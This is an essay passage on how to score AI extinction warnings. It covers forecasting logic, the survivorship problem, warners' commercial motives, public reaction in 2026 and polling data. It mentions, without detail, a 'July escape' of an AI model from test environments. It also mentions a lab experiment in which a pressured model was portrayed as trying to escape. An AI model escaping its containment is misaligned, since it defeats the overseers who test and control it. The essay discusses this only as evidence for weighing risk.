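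Marcus, who thinks the people warning of extinction have not explained how everyone would die, wrote that AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030. He will almost certainly be right, but that will hardly count against Hubinger. If Hubinger's risk is 10% over ten years and steady, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is only about 4%. If humanity survives 2030, someone who trusted the two men equally beforehand should still put about 49% on Hubinger's figure and 51% on Marcus's, though newspapers will probably treat the result as a clearer win for Marcus.

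### Why AI warnings are hard to score

Unlike tornado warnings, most AI warnings that give a date set it three to twenty years ahead, and many are about a single event that either happens or doesn't.

People try to make up for the missing cases by looking at earlier technologies. At the DealBook panel, the investor Sarah Guo said people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The advocate who looked for failed predictions checked this claim too and found only fears of local harm. Victorian doctors thought the motion of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad. New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their electric wires after a repairman died in them in public view in 1889. Some people did fear that the collider would destroy the planet, but physicists almost unanimously considered it safe, whereas many leading AI researchers are themselves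 giving the warnings about AI.

#### Nobody left to keep score

If an extinction warning comes true, nobody will be left to credit it, so anyone who judges such a warning will see what looks like a false alarm, however high the risk was.

Survival is some evidence against a risk, although some people dismiss it because nobody could have observed the alternative. Someone who plays Russian roulette ten times and lives has good reason to suspect that the gun was empty, even though they could not have noticed losing. A long quiet period should lower people's estimate of the risk, but they shouldn't count past survival as ten or twenty separate refutations.

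Forecasts of smaller harms can be scored in the ordinary way, so events such as the July escape are useful for testing warnings. People who expect AI to become uncontrollable can predict how often models will escape from test environments, and how secure those environments will be. If the escapes stop as models become more capable, there would be evidence against their view before 2030.

#### Prevention that nobody sees

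If OpenAI and its rivals learn from the July escape how to contain their models, the public won't see the escapes this prevents. GPT-2 was an unusually easy case to judge because outsiders copied the model and OpenAI later released it, so people could see what happened without the precaution. Nobody could safely run the same test on a system that might take over the world. If researchers solved the problem, people would probably tell them it had never existed, as they told the programmers who repaired computers before the year 2000.

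#### Warners who sell the product

Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Axios reports that many people saw the post as a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". As Serazio argues, a sincere warning can still work as advertising, so a listener can't judge from the seller's motive whether the risk is real.

Sellers more often use fear against their competitors' products. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, arranged public electrocutions of animals with alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse was selling. AI companies warn about their own products as well as their competitors'. Jones suspects that this helps them too, because they can then ask for regulations that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. This is possible, but it doesn't explain why Coxon resigned to give his warning.

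Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains instead that the public has accepted the industry's view of itself, in which brilliant men build machines that nobody else can understand. He thinks journalists therefore assume that the people who make AI must know best about its dangers. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." Ball would have preferred her to ask where the figure came from. A better interview would also have helped people judge the warning later, because when a warner explains the steps to a disaster, people can check those steps before the deadline.

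#### The loudest voice

Ball finds it odd that a 27-year-old junior researcher's resignation started the panic of September 2026 after famous scientists had been giving the same warning for years. The public is likely to remember the warning that spread most widely, which was Coxon's "end of the decade" rather than Hubinger's "above 10%" over ten years. People may therefore consider the warnings refuted in 2031, when Hubinger's ten-year period will have more than five years left.

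AI safety researchers also have trouble with how their supporters describe their work. One researcher complained that a popular social media account had made his team's experiment, which put a model under pressure, sound as if they had caught the model trying to escape in the real world. Another reader checked and thought the account had quoted the researcher almost word for word. Others replied that the account had changed the meaning by leaving out how the experiment worked. Few people outside the field will follow such an argument, and critics can quote the account to embarrass the movement.

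### How the public reacted in 2026

The view counts of three AI warnings only partly fit Roose's theory that people have been discounting such warnings since 2023, which implies that each new one should attract less attention. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his drew about one million in two days. But Coxon's post in September passed 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026).

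Lichtenberg, who compares the three, thinks the audience had changed more than the argument. By 2026 many Americans were angry about AI data centres. In one survey 77% worried about their electricity bills, and local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Hubinger's support also mattered, because he still worked at Anthropic and gave a number.

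Lichtenberg also suggests an explanation unrelated to evidence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran describe an "availability cascade", in which people repeat a claim because it seems plausible, and each repetition makes it seem more plausible. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 150 million views are no reason to trust Coxon more than Sharma. Cascades also make a warning's fame depend partly on luck, and the famous warnings are the ones people will later remember as failures.

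#### How people heard the number

Axios notes that researchers often use "10%" to express great uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Most people don't use the number that way, and would refuse to board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety told them that the next generation of aircraft had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios observes that people outside the labs increasingly hear such figures as a safety alarm.

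Alarm is a sensible reaction to a real 10% risk, but it could make later judgement harsher, because people who were alarmed may remember the warning as a prediction. Researchers also need to say whether their 10% is a calibrated forecast or a way of saying they don't know. People judging the warning after a decade without a disaster should not credit someone with a calibrated forecast if they said 10% because they had no idea.

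Other listeners compared the warning with failed warnings on other subjects. The writer Andrew Doyle thought people would instinctively dismiss Coxon because of doomsayers such as Guy McPherson, an ecologist who predicted that no humans would be left on Earth by 2026. Doyle thought they should resist that instinct, since many of the warnings about AI come from people who have built the systems.

#### Trump's changing answers

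Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Asked about the July escape, President Donald Trump had said "We're looking at controls", while stressing that the United States must stay ahead of China. But on 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) adds that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

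Three weeks later Trump announced a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). No AI warning's deadline passed between July and November, so these changes can't be a response to a failed warning.

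#### The polls

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The figures come from its first large poll in 2023 (YouGov), a smaller one that November (YouGov, 2023), and two more (YouGov, 2025).

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern was lowest in March 2025, three months after Roose spoke, as he would have expected if people were tiring of the warnings. It recovered within three months, even though there had still been no disaster. The changes are small, and the June poll alone had a margin of error of about four points, so the table doesn't show a strong cry-wolf effect or a steady rise in alarm.

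After Coxon's resignation, the averages hid a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. A week after Trump's "hoax" remark, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Trump may have caused some of the split, but liberals may also have grown more hostile to technology companies for other reasons. If the split lasts and 2030 passes without an AI disaster, politics may affect how people judge the warnings as strongly as it affected trust in scientists after Covid-19.

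Other polls gave higher figures for the public as a whole. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports one from mid-September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% therefore held both views, so distrust of the companies has not stopped many people from taking the danger seriously. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

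The wording of these questions matters a great deal. People who say they are "concerned" about extinction may mean that they think it is likely, or that it would be terrible if it happened. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled the following summer thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

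In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. They may not have meant "likely" literally, or they may have thought they could not make a difference. Support for caution was easier to find in September's polls, after Coxon's post. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.
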